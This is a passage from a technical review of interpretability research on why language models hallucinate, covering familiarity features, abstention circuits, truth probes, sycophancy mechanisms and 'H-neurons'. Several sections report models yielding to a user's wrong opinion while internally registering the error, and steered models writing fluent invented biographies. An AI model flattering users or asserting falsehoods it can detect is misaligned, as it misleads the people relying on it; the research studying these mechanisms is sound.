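The Karpathy case is the only natural hallucination that Lindsey and colleagues traced in this part of their study. They report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from those successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attends strongly to one name and weakly to another, even though models use attention to retrieve facts about a name.

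### Finding the recognition signal

An earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), linked recognition to attention. The researchers looked for signs of recognition in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. They prompted the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they excluded the rest.

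They then examined sparse autoencoder features at the last token of each name. For each feature, they calculated how often it was active on unknown names minus how often it was active on known ones. A feature active on 90% of unknown songs and 5% of known songs would score 0.85 for songs. They ranked the features by their lowest score across the four categories, so a feature active only on unknown songs would rank low. They excluded features active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text. To find features for known names, they reversed the subtraction.

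The best features came from the middle layers and worked in all four categories. One "unknown" feature was active on the made-up names "20 Angry Men" and "Michael Joordan", and another feature was active on the real film "12 Angry Men" and the real Michael Jordan. As a check, the researchers tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" features were more active on these titles.

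Steering these features changed how often the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined to answer. The researchers asked it 100 questions about unknown names in each setting. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline almost every time. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player. Refusals fell much further when the researchers edited the weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

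The pushes were about twice as long as the vector they were added to. Pushing random features equally hard served as a control, so the size of the push alone doesn't explain the result. But the experiment doesn't show that the much smaller changes that ordinarily occur in these features have the same effect.

The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, which was not trained to decline questions. Google added examples that encourage refusals only when it trained the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues infer that this later training used a recognition signal that already existed. Haiku's two responses to "Michael Batkin" also fit this explanation. A model may learn to detect unfamiliar names during pretraining, but it has to learn separately to respond to them with "I don't know".

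Recognition also affected recall. Gemma 2 uses a recall pathway similar to the one Geva and colleagues described, in which certain attention heads move facts from the name to the final token. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the "known" direction increased it. The "unknown" direction can therefore make a model both more likely to decline and less able to retrieve the fact.

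### Models that recognise a name but never decline

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) examined whether this account extends to newer models. He tested models from four families on Polish names, with a separate probe for each model. In the largest model of each family, the probe separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier using only the names' spelling reached 0.79, so spelling could explain some but not all of the result.

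Only one of these four models ever declined a question. The other three, Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B, gave 1,600 answers each, although their activations also distinguished real names from invented ones. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split among models questioned about people. Some often said they didn't recognise a name, while others always wrote a confident biography. Language models therefore don't all decline by default, and whether one does probably depends on its post-training.

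The exception in Brzezinka's study was Gemma-4-12B, which he steered in both directions. He computed a familiarity direction from the activations for known and unfamiliar athletes and added multiples of it at layer 30. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" reduced the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model then wrote fluent, made-up biographies. Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal and often garbled the text.

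These effects are stronger and more symmetrical than those in Gemma 2 2B, but the experiment used only 42 athletes in each group, and Brzezinka computed the direction from the same athletes he tested it on. He also applied the push at every token the model wrote, not only while it read the name. He acknowledges that the experiment shows the direction can control refusals but doesn't show that the model normally uses it to decide whether to answer.

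Factors other than familiarity also affect whether Gemma declines to answer. It declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about real cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a general caution about biographies. A direction in a much later layer had a separate effect on refusals. Pushing against it halved refusals for unfamiliar athletes, but pushing along it did not make the model decline questions about well-known athletes.

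### Recognising a name is not knowing the answer

The misfire account assumes that a model's familiarity with a name is a poor guide to whether it has a particular fact about it. Brzezinka's earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), supports this. It measured how unevenly activity was spread over the neurons of Bielik models. This measure could flag an invented name such as "Roman Lewandowicz", but it could not reliably show whether the model would falsely credit the real footballer Robert Lewandowski with winning a world championship.

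Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature that tracks errors somewhat more closely. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 on questions that the chat version of Gemma 2B answered. It was also active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The model still gave the wrong answers, so the feature's signal was too weak, or too poorly connected to refusals, to prevent them.

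Unfamiliar names can also lead models to invent answers. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four assistant models with questions about made-up subjects, covering 15 kinds of relation. The models often answered when they should have declined, more so for some relations than others. The best explanation the study found was the relation's *linearity*, meaning how well a single fixed linear rule converts a subject's vector into the vector for its answer. Models tended to invent answers more often for more linear relations, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 depending on the model.

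The study's hypothesis is that such a rule can produce a plausible answer for any subject, even one the model has never encountered, which makes the gap in its knowledge harder to detect. A correlation doesn't prove this, but differences in how familiar the subjects are can't explain the result, because every subject was invented. The kind of fact requested seems to matter as well as the subject's name.

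### Does the model start by declining or by answering?

In Lindsey and colleagues' account, Haiku starts out set to decline, and recognition then overrides that default. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* found a different order in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The researchers looked at the token scores just before the model writes its first word. They calculated a margin by taking the highest score of any token that would begin an answer and subtracting the highest score of any token that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and this prediction matched the model's behaviour 97.6% of the time.

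Some of the questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. The margin was usually lower for these than for answerable questions, but it was still positive for 27% of them. The models therefore detected a problem but still answered. The LessWrong forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports a similar separation between answerability and abstention in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

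To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward layer. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first with pressure to keep the gates open and then with pressure to close them. A part whose gate stayed open despite pressure to close counted as promoting an answer, and one whose gate stayed closed despite pressure to open counted as promoting abstention. In a typical model, about 5% of parts met either criterion. Those promoting an answer tended to come in earlier layers, while those promoting abstention came later and often failed to reverse the margin.

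As expected, removing the abstention parts made the models answer more often, with 17.1% of cases switching from abstaining to answering and 7.8% switching the other way. But removing the answer-promoting parts also made the models answer more, with 31.7% switching to an answer and only 3.4% to abstention. The researchers explain that these parts help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and that it loses this ability without them. Describing them as just promoting answers is therefore misleading.

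Both accounts may be right, because they concern different models and questions. Haiku's circuit responds to unfamiliar names, while many of the unanswerable questions lacked an answer for other reasons. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* also excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, so it doesn't cover cases like Karpathy's paper or Obama's birthplace.

Neither study explains how *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before answering, decide whether to abstain. These models have more chances to notice that they lack a fact, but *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often show signs of recognising an unanswerable question while working on it, but answer it anyway.

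A reasoning model may write hundreds of words between reading a name and answering, so what it writes could matter more than its initial familiarity with the name. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* offers a little evidence on this. Its signals followed some reversals while a model was writing, but the researchers say they only partly understand that stage.

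## False answers from models that hold the true one

A model can recognise a name, hold the requested fact and still answer wrongly. Simhi and colleagues call these errors HK+, and errors from ignorance HK−. They found that different models make HK+ errors on different questions, so they recommend training each model's error detector on data built for that model.

Simhi and colleagues inferred what a model knew from its answers. Other researchers look for the right answer in its activations.

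### Reading the words that state the answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They tested four Mistral and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion weights on ten datasets, and counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. Their probes read the model's activations at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, whereas earlier probes usually read them at the end of the question or response. On trivia questions, this raised the AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct from 0.71 at the last token to 0.85. The best method that used only the model's output probabilities reached 0.75.

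A probe that detects errors may be detecting only uncertainty, so its success doesn't show that the model holds the right answer. The researchers therefore sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick one. Accuracy changed little on questions that the model usually got right. It rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question that the model usually got wrong, or on which it alternated between a right and a wrong answer. There, the activations indicated the right answer even though the model seldom or only sometimes wrote it.

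Probes were worse at predicting that a model would keep repeating the same wrong answer (AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67) than that it would scatter its guesses over many different answers (0.84 to 0.90). Cheang and colleagues had similar trouble detecting errors that rest on a strong association, such as the one between Obama and Chicago.

### Measuring hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea of hidden knowledge into a measurement. They collect many candidate answers to a question, give each a score, and form every pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate. The model's knowledge of the fact is then

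K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

*External* scores use only the model's output probabilities, while *internal* scores can use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external one.

One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B was most likely to write "BMW", with a probability of 0.761. "Volvo" came second with 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" came last, so scoring answers by this probability put the correct answer higher in only three pairs. The researchers then asked Gemma whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "True" as the score, which ranked five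 pairs correctly. A linear probe on the activations ranked all eight correctly.

The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and added the correct answer if it was not among them. The probe gave a higher K than any external score for every model and every kind of question. On average, K was 40% higher in relative terms, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

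On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases could be luck, since a correct answer can rank first by chance when there are few wrong candidates.

The practical gain was small. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the most probable answer raised it to 22.3%. When the correct answer was always among the candidates, accuracy with the probe reached 32.0%. The comparison with external scores also gives the probe some advantage, because it was trained on labelled answers to the same four kinds of question and the external scores were not.

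### Hidden, or behind a badly placed threshold?

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already visible in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the model answered "YES" every time, so it scored 50%. An internal probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

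The researchers then subtracted the model's score for "NO" from its score for "YES". Without a probe, this margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Suppose the margin is about 6 for valid conclusions and about 4 for invalid ones. The model answers "YES" whenever the margin is above 0, so it accepts both kinds, but a threshold of 5 would separate them. Fitting one such threshold on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it moved the margins back to around 0.

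In models with 4 and 8 billion weights, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.01 higher than the margin's, so reading the activations added almost nothing to the output probabilities for this task.

This doesn't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured. K depends only on how a score ranks the answers, so shifting every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The tasks also differ, since a model that checks a conclusion is given the premises and doesn't have to recall a fact. But in both studies, the answer a model wrote was a poor measure of what its output probabilities contained. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, asking the model whether an answer was true always revealed more knowledge than measuring the probability that it would write that answer.

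### Fitting a truth direction

The probes described so far evaluate a model's own answers. Researchers have also studied whether models represent truth in general, as a single direction in their activations.

To find a direction that separates true statements from false ones, researchers feed a model many statements labelled true or false and record the vector at one layer, often at the last token. The simplest probe subtracts the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones. If the average is (1, 2) for false statements and (3, 1) for true ones, the direction is (2, −1). A new statement with the vector (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4. The point halfway between the averages, (2, 1.5), scores 2.5, so the probe classifies the new statement as true. Logistic regression, another common method, learns the weights that best separate the labelled examples.

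Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that true and false factual statements separate linearly in this way. They fitted their probes to plain statements without chat formatting. Their work and several related studies found that such probes often carry over to other subjects, so one plane can separate "2 + 2 = 4" from "The capital city of France is Rome." Marks and Tegmark also found that negation can shift the direction. A truth direction can be used to predict a model's answers, and pushing activations along it can change them.

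### Why such a direction would form

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that a base model learns to tell true statements from false ones, without being trained to label them, because false statements tend to appear together. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the words that follow.

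They found some evidence of this clustering in about 2,900 news articles in which annotators had marked whether events had happened. The annotators marked about 2.1% of the event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as they would have been if falsehoods were scattered at random.

To show that clustering is enough, the researchers built a toy world in which each example contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first pair to find out whether to expect a correct attribute in the second. When there are very many attributes, this saves

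H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when predicting the last word. That is 1 bit if half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The toy model is a transformer with one attention layer, and it detects falsehoods by cancellation. In simplified form, the word "France" adds a vector for the expected answer, Paris, and subtracts a vector for France. The word "Paris" adds a vector for its country, France, and subtracts one for Paris, so the contributions cancel. If the text has "Rome" in place of "Paris", the sum is Paris − France + Italy − Rome, in which no terms cancel.

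Like other transformers, the model then rescales its vector to a fixed length. If each contribution has length 1 and points in its own direction, the uncancelled sum has length 2. Suppose the vector also has a constant component of 1. Its total length is 1 after the true statement and √(1 + 4), or about 2.24, after the false one. Rescaling to length 1 leaves the constant component at 1 after the true statement but reduces it to about 0.45 after the false one. A linear probe can detect that difference. The part of the vector that supports the next correct answer shrinks in the same way, so the model is less confident after a falsehood. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the rescaling step, no linear probe could separate true from false at this point in their model.

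Training had two phases. With 99% true examples, a slightly more flexible version of the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that point it assigned the correct attribute a probability near 1, even after a false opening. A linear truth signal appeared fairly abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the model began assigning the correct attribute a lower probability after a false opening. The signal emerged later with 99.9% true examples and did not emerge with 100%. Small transformers trained on natural-language sentences went through the same two phases.

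Llama-3-8B behaved similarly. The correct completion of a sentence was about 4.6 times less likely when the prompt began with two false sentences than when it began with two true ones. Moving the activations towards "true" made the correct completion more likely again. The researchers present the toy model as one possible route to a truth direction, and do not claim that large models use the same circuit. Still, their hypothesis suggests that a model might give a false answer when it holds the true one because it was trained to predict more falsehoods after reading one.

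### How a user's opinion displaces the answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, traced sycophancy through a model's layers. They gave seven models with about 7 billion weights multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a remark such as "I believe the right answer is B". The suggested answer was always wrong, and the models chose it 63.7% of the time on average.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the logit lens showed no clear preference among the options in the first ten layers. The right answer then pulled ahead when the prompt left out the remark, but the user's answer pulled ahead when the prompt included it. The user's answer took a decisive lead at around layer 19, and the right answer had not built up a strong lead before then.

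The researchers also swapped vectors between the two kinds of run, which reduced or induced sycophancy depending on the direction. But for Llama they did this at layer 32, the last layer, where the vector already largely determines the next word, so that swap reveals little about how the wrong answer arose.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after the user gave a different option as their opinion. They copied the vector at the last token, one layer at a time, from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far the model returned to its original answer.

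Such a swap could affect any process that selects an answer, so the experiment included a control without an opinion. In the control, the right answer and a wrong one exchanged letters, which gave the model a legitimate reason to choose a different letter. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, swaps from the control runs had an effect only from layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. Swaps that removed the opinion already had an effect at around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token before the model retrieves its answer, and biases that retrieval.

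In Llama, a small group of early attention heads carries a signal that contributes to sycophancy. Ablating these heads removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy only slightly. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread over more heads.

The heads do more than copy a letter. When the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element", eight of the ten most influential heads were the same as before. When the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four were the same. Several heads that were influential only under this vaguer pressure encoded the model's original answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that they suppress it. Sycophancy may therefore have at least two mechanisms, one that promotes the user's answer and one that weakens the model's own.

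### Does the model register the user's mistake?

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models still detect a user's error when they agree with it. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, he ranked attention heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements, then by how differently they responded to correct and incorrect user opinions. A median of 67% of the top heads were the same in both rankings.

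Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its sycophancy rate from 28% to 81%. These heads therefore help the model resist a false opinion, unlike the heads that Chen and colleagues ablated, which help the opinion sway its answers. Accuracy at judging isolated facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%, so the model can judge facts without the shared heads. In a model with 70 billion weights, silencing the shared heads had no clear effect, which Pandey attributes to backup routes, but other interventions on the same signal still had one.

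Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found much less overlap. Their probes for ordinary truth performed almost at chance on sycophantic answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with an AUROC of about 0.55. But the two studies made different comparisons. Pandey compared activations before the model answered, between cases where the user was right and cases where the user was wrong. Ying and colleagues compared activations during the answer, between cases where the model kept its original choice and cases where it abandoned it. A model could detect that a user is wrong without representing its own agreement as false.

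Post-training may widen this separation. Probes for factual and other ordinary truths detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

Researchers also disagree about whether claimed expertise affects sycophancy. Wang and colleagues found that it changed sycophancy rates by at most 4.4% in any model, and that Llama's activations hardly distinguished a beginner from an expert. But *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) reports that models answering medical questions followed wrong hints more often when the source had more authority. Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B, so the prompts probably explain the difference. Wang and colleagues had users describe their own level in an academic subject, while Joswin and colleagues attributed the hints to various personas.

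Joswin and colleagues also describe the right answer as "actively erased" in a late layer, whereas Chen and colleagues describe its retrieval as diverted. Letting the model reason in writing only partly restored the answer.

### Misleading and irrelevant context

Text that doesn't come from the user can displace an answer in a similar way. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) placed a persuasive passage for a wrong option before a multiple-choice question. They then replaced each component's output with its output from a run with a neutral passage. In four model families, only a few attention heads in the middle layers made much difference.

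These heads copy whichever option they attend to. In Llama-3, the most important head writes one of four distinct vectors, one for each option. When persuasion succeeds, its output jumps from the right option's vector to a wrong option's, with no gradual loss of confidence. Sun and colleagues found that earlier heads, which attend to keywords in the passage, caused this shift in attention. Feed-forward layers contributed much less, although Gao and colleagues link a similar tendency, over-compliance, to individual neurons in those layers.

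Text placed before a question can displace an answer the model has learned, even when the text doesn't contradict that answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which models given other text first failed to use a learned answer in over 60% of cases, even if the text was irrelevant. For example, a passage about medieval poetry could be enough to disrupt a model's answer about who directed *The Dark Knight*.

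*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2025) found heads can switch between favouring memory and favouring context when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly. The heads that Chen and colleagues and Sun and colleagues identified may therefore behave differently under other kinds of pressure. This switching also makes the balance between memory and context harder for developers to adjust than if each head had a fixed role.

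### Why an override is not yet a lie

A sycophantic answer contradicts the answer the model gives when asked neutrally, so it meets one of the two conditions in Ren and colleagues' definition of a lie. The other condition is intent, which none of these experiments tests. They show that an opinion or a passage redirects the model's attention, which doesn't require a goal of misleading anyone.

In seven models, 25% to 74% of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads when Pandey instructed the models to state falsehoods. He uses "lying" only for a signal that distinguishes true from false assertions, and makes no claim about intent. The overlap therefore doesn't show deliberate deception, which would still require the functional evidence of an objective that Shi and colleagues ask for.

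### Do these probes detect truth?

Most of the evidence for hidden knowledge and truth directions depends on probes, which can use any property that differs between their true and false examples, such as how plausible a sentence sounds or how a dataset phrases its errors. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that truthfulness representations rely on superficial resemblance. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites a study in which predictors trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as probes on a particular model, which suggests that models have little private information about whether their own answers are correct.

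Villuri and colleagues tested whether the probe was responding to plausibility by removing the premises from their logic problems. It is impossible to tell whether a conclusion follows without its premises, but the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817 without them, compared with 0.962 with them. Much of the signal therefore came from the conclusions alone. Negated sentences were especially easy to spot. But for false conclusions that rearranged the words of the true one, the AUROC was only 0.592 without premises, compared with 0.915 with them.

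A second task closed this loophole completely. The model had to check an ant's final position after a series of moves, and every false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone did not reveal whether it was correct. On short paths, the probe scored 0.704, while the margin between "YES" and "NO" scored only 0.587. On longer paths, which the model couldn't follow, the probe fell to 0.581. The activations therefore contain some information about correctness that surface cues cannot explain, though less than ordinary tests suggest.

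Surface features are harder to control for in free-form answers. When a 4-billion-weight model wrote its own conclusions, ten visible features such as length and format predicted correctness better than a probe did, with an AUROC of about 0.95 compared with 0.82. Gekhman and colleagues' test is less exposed to this problem because their probe had to rank short answers of the same type to a single question.

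Probes handle negation better in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) fitted probes to affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes worked on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Probe failures in small models are therefore weak evidence about larger ones.

A change of task is a more serious problem for probes. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset usually scored above chance on others, but rarely did better than the model's output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that when probes were restricted to a few activations, those trained on different tasks used almost entirely different activations.

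Ying and colleagues reply that a probe can fail to transfer even if a general truth direction exists, because training on one kind of statement mixes general and specific signals. Their probes did transfer well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A single probe trained on all their datasets, including the sycophantic answers, performed well on each. This shows that one direction can fit all these cases, but it doesn't show that the direction would fit new ones, and Ying and colleagues warn that it may still miss new kinds of deception. The model also may not use the direction. In Llama-8B, steering along it slightly weakened the preference for correct answers, while steering along most of the specific directions strengthened it.

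A probe may also detect the answer expected in a given situation rather than the true one. If a model gives the expected answer in every training example, and that answer is always true, accuracy figures cannot show which of the two the probe has learned to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that such a probe can pass validation and then fail when the expected answer is not the true one. Adding examples in which the two differed produced a probe that recovered the truth perfectly in the final layer of the main model tested, though only on one task and with more training data.

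None of these controls separates truth from what people usually write. In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy world, a "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood. However, the direction that separated claims people believed in a past era from claims false for that era was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, which is one piece of evidence that the probes don't simply track popular belief. A more direct test would use falsehoods that are common in training text and rare truths that the model can be shown to know by some other means.

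## Neurons that predict true and false answers

The probes described so far read a layer's whole activation vector, to which thousands of neurons contribute. In December 2025, Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported that the activity of fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons is enough to predict whether its answer is false. They named these *H-neurons*, for "hallucination-associated neurons". Amplifying them also made models more likely to go along with false premises, misleading passages and harmful requests.

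### Collecting right and wrong answers

A single wrong answer may be an accident, because a model picks its words partly at random. The researchers therefore had each model answer each question ten times, using questions from TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They kept a question only if all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong, and collected 1,000 of each kind. A refusal such as "I don't know" did not count as a wrong answer. A hallucination in this dataset is therefore a false answer to a question that the model got wrong all ten times.

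This rule mostly selects facts that the model lacks. Simhi and colleagues used a similar test, with six attempts, to classify a fact as unknown. The ten wrong answers don't have to match, so the dataset can include both fixed misconceptions and scattered guesses. It contains no cases in which a user or document pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

The researchers then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to mark the words in each response that state the answer, called *answer tokens*. In "The Java Trench is part of the Pacific Ocean", the answer tokens are "Pacific Ocean", and the rest only repeats the question.

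### Measuring a neuron's contribution

A neuron's activation is a poor guide to its influence, because a neuron with a high activation may have a very short output vector. Gao and colleagues instead used a score called CETT. For neuron j at one token, it is

CETT_j = ‖h_j‖ / ‖h‖

where h_j is the vector that the neuron adds, h is the vector that its whole feed-forward layer adds, and ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector.

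The toy neuron from the first section, for example, has an activation of 1.76 and the output vector (0.5, −1), so it adds (0.88, −1.76), which has a length of about 1.97. If the other neurons in the layer add (2.12, 5.76), the layer's total output is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. The neuron's score is then 1.97/5, or about 0.39.

The other neurons' combined vector has a length of about 6.14, which would give them a score of 1.23. The two scores add up to more than 1 because the vectors partly cancel, so the score is not strictly a share of the output. The score also ignores direction, so a high score shows that a neuron contributed a lot but not which answer it supported. If the neuron had added (−0.88, 1.76) and the total had stayed the same, its score would still be 0.39, but it would favour "Indian" over "Pacific".

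The abbreviation comes from Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), who introduced "cumulative errors of tail truncation" in *ReLU² Wins*, a paper about making models faster. They wanted to skip neurons that contribute little, so they used the ratio to measure the error from removing all the neurons in a layer whose outputs fell below some length. Skipping about 70% of neurons in LLaMA-2 7B gave a ratio of only 0.2 and reduced benchmark performance by about 1%. Gao and colleagues apply the ratio to one neuron at a time rather than to a group.

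They then averaged each neuron's scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens in the response. If the toy neuron scored 0.39 on "Pacific" and 0.21 on "Ocean", its answer score would be 0.30.

### Selecting a few neurons

Each response provides two lists of scores, one for its answer tokens and one for its other tokens, with one score per neuron. The 2,000 examples give 4,000 lists. The researchers trained a classifier to pick out the 1,000 lists that come from the answer tokens of false answers. Among the other 3,000, the lists from correct answers help rule out neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact, and the lists from non-answer tokens help rule out neurons that are active throughout a response.

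In the text of their paper and the notes published with their code, Gao and colleagues treat false answer tokens as the positive class. One equation in the paper reverses the labels, assigning 1 to correct answers and 0 to false ones. Taken literally, it would make H-neurons a sign of correct answers.

The classifier is a logistic regression. From the neurons' scores x and their learned weights θ, it computes a sum s and converts it into a probability p that the answer is false:

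s = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ + …

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose only two neurons have nonzero weights, 4 and −6, and their scores are 0.3 and 0.1. Then s = 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, and the probability is about 0.65.

The researchers used an *L1 penalty* to keep most weights at zero. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …), so a neuron keeps a nonzero weight only if this reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer neurons with nonzero weights. The H-neurons are those with positive weights. A higher contribution from one of them makes the classifier more likely to predict that the answer is false.

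The sparsity penalty can exclude a neuron that always rises and falls with another, because the classifier needs only one of them. A neuron's absence from the list therefore doesn't show that it is irrelevant. According to the notes on the code, a classifier without the penalty is typically 1% to 3% more accurate, so some of the useful signal lies outside the selected neurons.

The researchers chose the penalty strength that gave the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and the model's own accuracy on TriviaQA with the H-neurons suppressed. They wanted to avoid selecting neurons that the model needs for other purposes. So if a model still answers trivia well with its H-neurons suppressed, that is partly because of how the researchers selected them.

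### Detecting false answers

The researchers tested the classifiers on one response per question, with equal numbers of true and false answers, so that guessing would score 50%. They used new TriviaQA questions, the similar NQ-Open dataset, and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. A fourth set asked about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". For comparison, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the accuracy of the H-neuron classifiers in per cent, with the accuracy of the random-neuron classifiers in brackets.

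| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
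| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The H-neurons did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and by at least ten percentage points in 21. The sets of H-neurons are also very small. Gemma-3-4B has 348,160 feed-forward neurons, according to *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), and Gao and colleagues selected about 0.01% of them, or roughly 35. In Llama-3.1-8B, they selected roughly nine of about 459,000.

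Randomly chosen neurons usually beat guessing too. In Mistral-7B, they correctly classified 80.9% of cases involving invented things, only about ten points below the H-neurons. Information about whether an answer is false is therefore spread widely through the network, though it is more concentrated in the H-neurons.

The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, whose H-neurons scored 43.1% on questions about invented things, worse than both guessing and the random neurons. The same nine or so neurons worked on the other three sets. The larger Llama model scored 96.7% on the same test, so the failure doesn't extend to the whole model family. But this result contradicts the paper's statement that H-neurons outperform random ones in every setting.

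The high scores on questions about invented things also call for caution. A question about a made-up medicine has no true answer, so a truthful response has to decline to answer or object to the premise. A classifier that only distinguishes confident answers from refusals could therefore do well on this test.

On real questions, an H-neuron could predict errors without causing them, like the signal for obscure places in the earlier toy example. For example, a neuron that responds to rare names would contribute more to false answers than to true ones, and none of the three contrasts in the training data would rule it out.

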